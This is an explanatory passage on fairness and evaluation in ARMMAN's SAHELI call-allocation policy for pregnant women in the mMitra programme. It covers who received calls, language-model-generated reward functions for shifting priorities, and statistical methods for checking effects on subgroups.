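These results are promising but fragile. If the calls had no effect and the 23 answers were independent, there would still be a 32% chance of two or more p-values below 0.05. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to the women in it already listening more. They interpret the birth-weight result as a sign of better knowledge, but the scoring counts only answers of 2.5 kg or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reports a 2.2 kg baby gets no credit. About 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight.

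The policy selected 4,495 women in each group, but only 701 in the called group and 850 in the other reached the end of the survey stage. The researchers excluded women who didn't answer the health worker's call, which they could do only in the called group. Women who answer calls may differ from those who don't, and matching the groups by Whittle index can't fully correct for that. The results also compare called and uncalled women as a whole, so they don't show which mothers benefited.

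### Who received the calls

ARMMAN wanted the calls to favour women with less income and education, although the reward counts every woman equally. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, checked afterwards whether they did. Women with no schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called. Households with a monthly income of 5,000–10,000 rupees made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those called. The published check doesn't cover age.

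The policy therefore favoured these disadvantaged women only because women with their details happened to have high indices. The equity index at Lake Como helped the river by a similar coincidence. Such an advantage could disappear if the data or prediction method changed, even if the goal stayed the same. Verma and colleagues suggest that future work build such priorities into the reward.

A larger share of calls also doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit. The figures don't show how many extra weeks women with no schooling listened or whether their health improved.

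They also don't show who was never considered for a call. SAHELI skips women who haven't listened to any message for six weeks, since many of these numbers are wrong or out of service. That saves calls, but it may also exclude a woman whose husband keeps the phone. In the 2024 trial, removing inactive women cut the pool from 34,453 women to 19,970. A group check should therefore start from everyone who enrolled.

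### Asking a language model to change the priorities

A health worker who wants to favour certain mothers has to express that wish as a reward. That reward can be learned from the choices staff would like to see. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) tested this on past data from 2,127 women. Each woman had a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and having no phone of her own. Under the learned rewards, most of the reallocated calls moved from women with 0 or 1 points to women with 2 or 3.

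Another approach is to describe the wish in plain language. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave requests such as favouring older mothers to Gemini Pro, an early version of Google's language model. The method works as follows:

1. The language model reads the request and a list of the women's recorded features, and writes several possible rewards as computer code.
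2. A computer trains a policy on each reward and simulates the calls.
3. The language model sees how engagement is distributed across age, income and other groups, and picks the reward that best fits the request.
4. It uses that reward as a starting point for another round.

The researchers tried 16 requests in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 matches calling women at random and 1 matches a policy trained on the reward they had in mind. The average score was 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the usual policy that values everyone equally, and the policies for 11 of the 16 requests scored at least 0.9.

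A reward written by a language model can score well without matching the intended one. When the request was to favour older mothers, a week of listening by the oldest women counted 21 times as much as a week by anyone else in the researchers' reward, but only 1.2 times as much in one of the model's. Vague requests caused more trouble. By "technically challenged" women, the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or family phone, but on average only 6% of the features the model used were the ones they intended. Newer models may misread such requests less often, but a health worker would still need to check the result.

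Even a request that the language model interprets correctly can affect women the request doesn't mention. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that a request to favour low-income women reduced engagement among highly educated women. When asked to favour two groups at once, such as older women and women with little education, the model sometimes picked a reward that harmed one of them, even though another available reward was better for both.

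In their remedy, the language model still writes 20 possible rewards, but a separate program scores each one on every request and selects the winner with a welfare function, such as the sum, the product or the minimum. The user can also add the aim of keeping the distribution of engagement across all other features close to what it was. The table shows the combined percentage gain for the favoured groups and the average unintended shift in the other features, where 0 means no change.

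| How the reward was chosen | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, original request | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model, also told to avoid side effects | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Welfare function, original request | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Welfare function, with side effects as an extra aim | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Telling the language model to avoid side effects hardly reduced them and eliminated the gain. The welfare function alone roughly doubled the gain but left the side effects in place. Side effects fell by two thirds only when the program scored them explicitly, so someone has to decide in advance which ones matter. The rise from 13.1 to 15.4 may be due to chance, given the reported margins.

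None of these methods for changing the priorities has been shown to help real mothers, because all the results come from simulations. Verma and colleagues had real data on how women behaved without calls, but they invented part of the data on how women responded to calls, because health workers had made too few to estimate this well. The size of the side effects therefore depends partly on those invented responses. Kim and colleagues tested their p-mean portfolios on data from the same programme.

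### Running a group check

An evaluator should choose the groups and measures before seeing any results. With enough ways to divide people by age, income and education, some group will appear to lose by chance, and another division will make the loss disappear. An evaluator who tests 20 unaffected groups at the usual 5% level will get one false alarm on average.

The deployed policy should be compared with the old practice over the same period, ideally with people assigned to each at random. Engagement in mMitra usually falls over time, so a before-and-after comparison could make a helpful policy look harmful.

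Each group's result also needs a margin of error. For a drop-out rate *d* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

With a drop-out rate of 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and about 1 point for 10,000. The margin for the difference between two separate groups of equal size is about 1.4 times as large. The next table shows an invented check with 10,000 women under each policy.

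| Group | Women per policy | Still listening, old practice | Still listening, new policy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own phone | 8,000 | 50% | 54% | +4 ± 1.5 |
| Shared phone | 1,900 | 40% | 38% | −2 ± 3.1 |
| Phone owner unknown | 100 | 40% | 45% | +5 ± 13.7 |

Overall, the new policy gains almost 3 points. Women with their own phone clearly benefit. For women who share a phone, the effect could be anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1, so the evaluator can't yet say that the policy harms them. The gap between the two groups is 6 points, plus or minus 3.5, so women who share a phone clearly do worse under the policy than women with their own. The result for the last group is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

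Small groups are the hardest to protect because harm to them is hard to detect. Measuring the policy's effect on women with no schooling to within 2 points would take about 4,800 of them under each policy. They make up 2.8% of those enrolled, so an ordinary trial would need about 343,000 women, nearly as many as SAHELI has served in total. A trial that deliberately recruits more women from small groups can be much smaller. Without that, "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial included too few of these women to detect harm.

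### When people compete for the same calls

These margins assume that one woman's result doesn't depend on who else is in the trial. In SAHELI it does, because a woman gets a call only if her index is high enough compared with everyone else's. Adding a few women with higher indices can take calls away from others. A trial group of 3,000 women is therefore not 3,000 independent observations, and standard tests may not give the right margins.

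In 2025, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, in *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*, published a method that deals with this. Earlier studies had compared everyone in the policy's group with everyone in the control group. But many women in the policy's group never receive a call, and their ordinary ups and downs add noise without revealing anything about the calls. The new method runs the policy on the control group as well, without making any calls, and records whom it would have chosen. It then compares the two sets of chosen women:

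$$\text{Effect per call}=\frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{called}}Y_i-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{would have been called}}Y_j\Big)$$

*K* is the number of calls, and *Y* is the number of weeks a woman was engaged. Boehmer and colleagues prove that, in large enough groups, the error of this estimate follows a normal distribution, so evaluators can calculate valid margins despite the competition. They prove the same for the older comparison, but its margins are much wider. In simulated trials based on mMitra data, with 5,000 women per group and a fifth of them called, the average margin was 0.67 weeks per call with the older comparison and 0.22 with the new method. The new method's 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.8% of the time.

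The researchers then reanalysed the trial of decision-focused learning. Across all six weeks of calls, the evidence for an effect was borderline, partly because the trial called 60% of the women, including many who had little to gain. The benefit was statistically significant for women called in the first week, and also for those called in the first two, three, four or five weeks. The proof covers only the simplest analysis, for the first week, and the researchers checked the others by simulation. They chose these periods after the trial, but the consistent results make chance a less likely explanation.

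An evaluator could apply the same idea to a social group, for example by comparing women with no schooling who received a call with similarly unschooled women in the control group who would have received one. Boehmer and colleagues didn't test this use, and they warn that fairness needs its own assessment. The evaluator would also have to report what share of each group the policy called. If the policy calls 30% of one group and each call adds 0.5 weeks of listening, the group gains 0.15 weeks per woman. If it calls 10% of another group and each call adds 0.8 weeks, that group gains only 0.08 weeks per woman.

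### Groups that nobody recorded

ARMMAN doesn't collect caste or religion for mMitra, so nobody can check whether SAHELI treats women differently by caste or religion. Leaving this information out protects privacy and stops the policy from using it directly. But language, income and education may be related to caste and religion, so the policy could still disadvantage a group that isn't recorded in its data. ARMMAN's evaluation framework includes plans to break down results by caste, class, religion, age and tribal status. ARMMAN could do this for SAHELI by asking a random sample of women for this information, with their consent, and not letting the policy use their answers.

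Even complete records wouldn't settle which differences are fair. ARMMAN regards extra calls to women with no schooling as a success, but a woman with some schooling who stopped listening might disagree. A comparison with the old practice can also miss an injustice that both policies share. If neither policy ever reaches women whose husbands keep the phone, the comparison will correctly show no change for those women.
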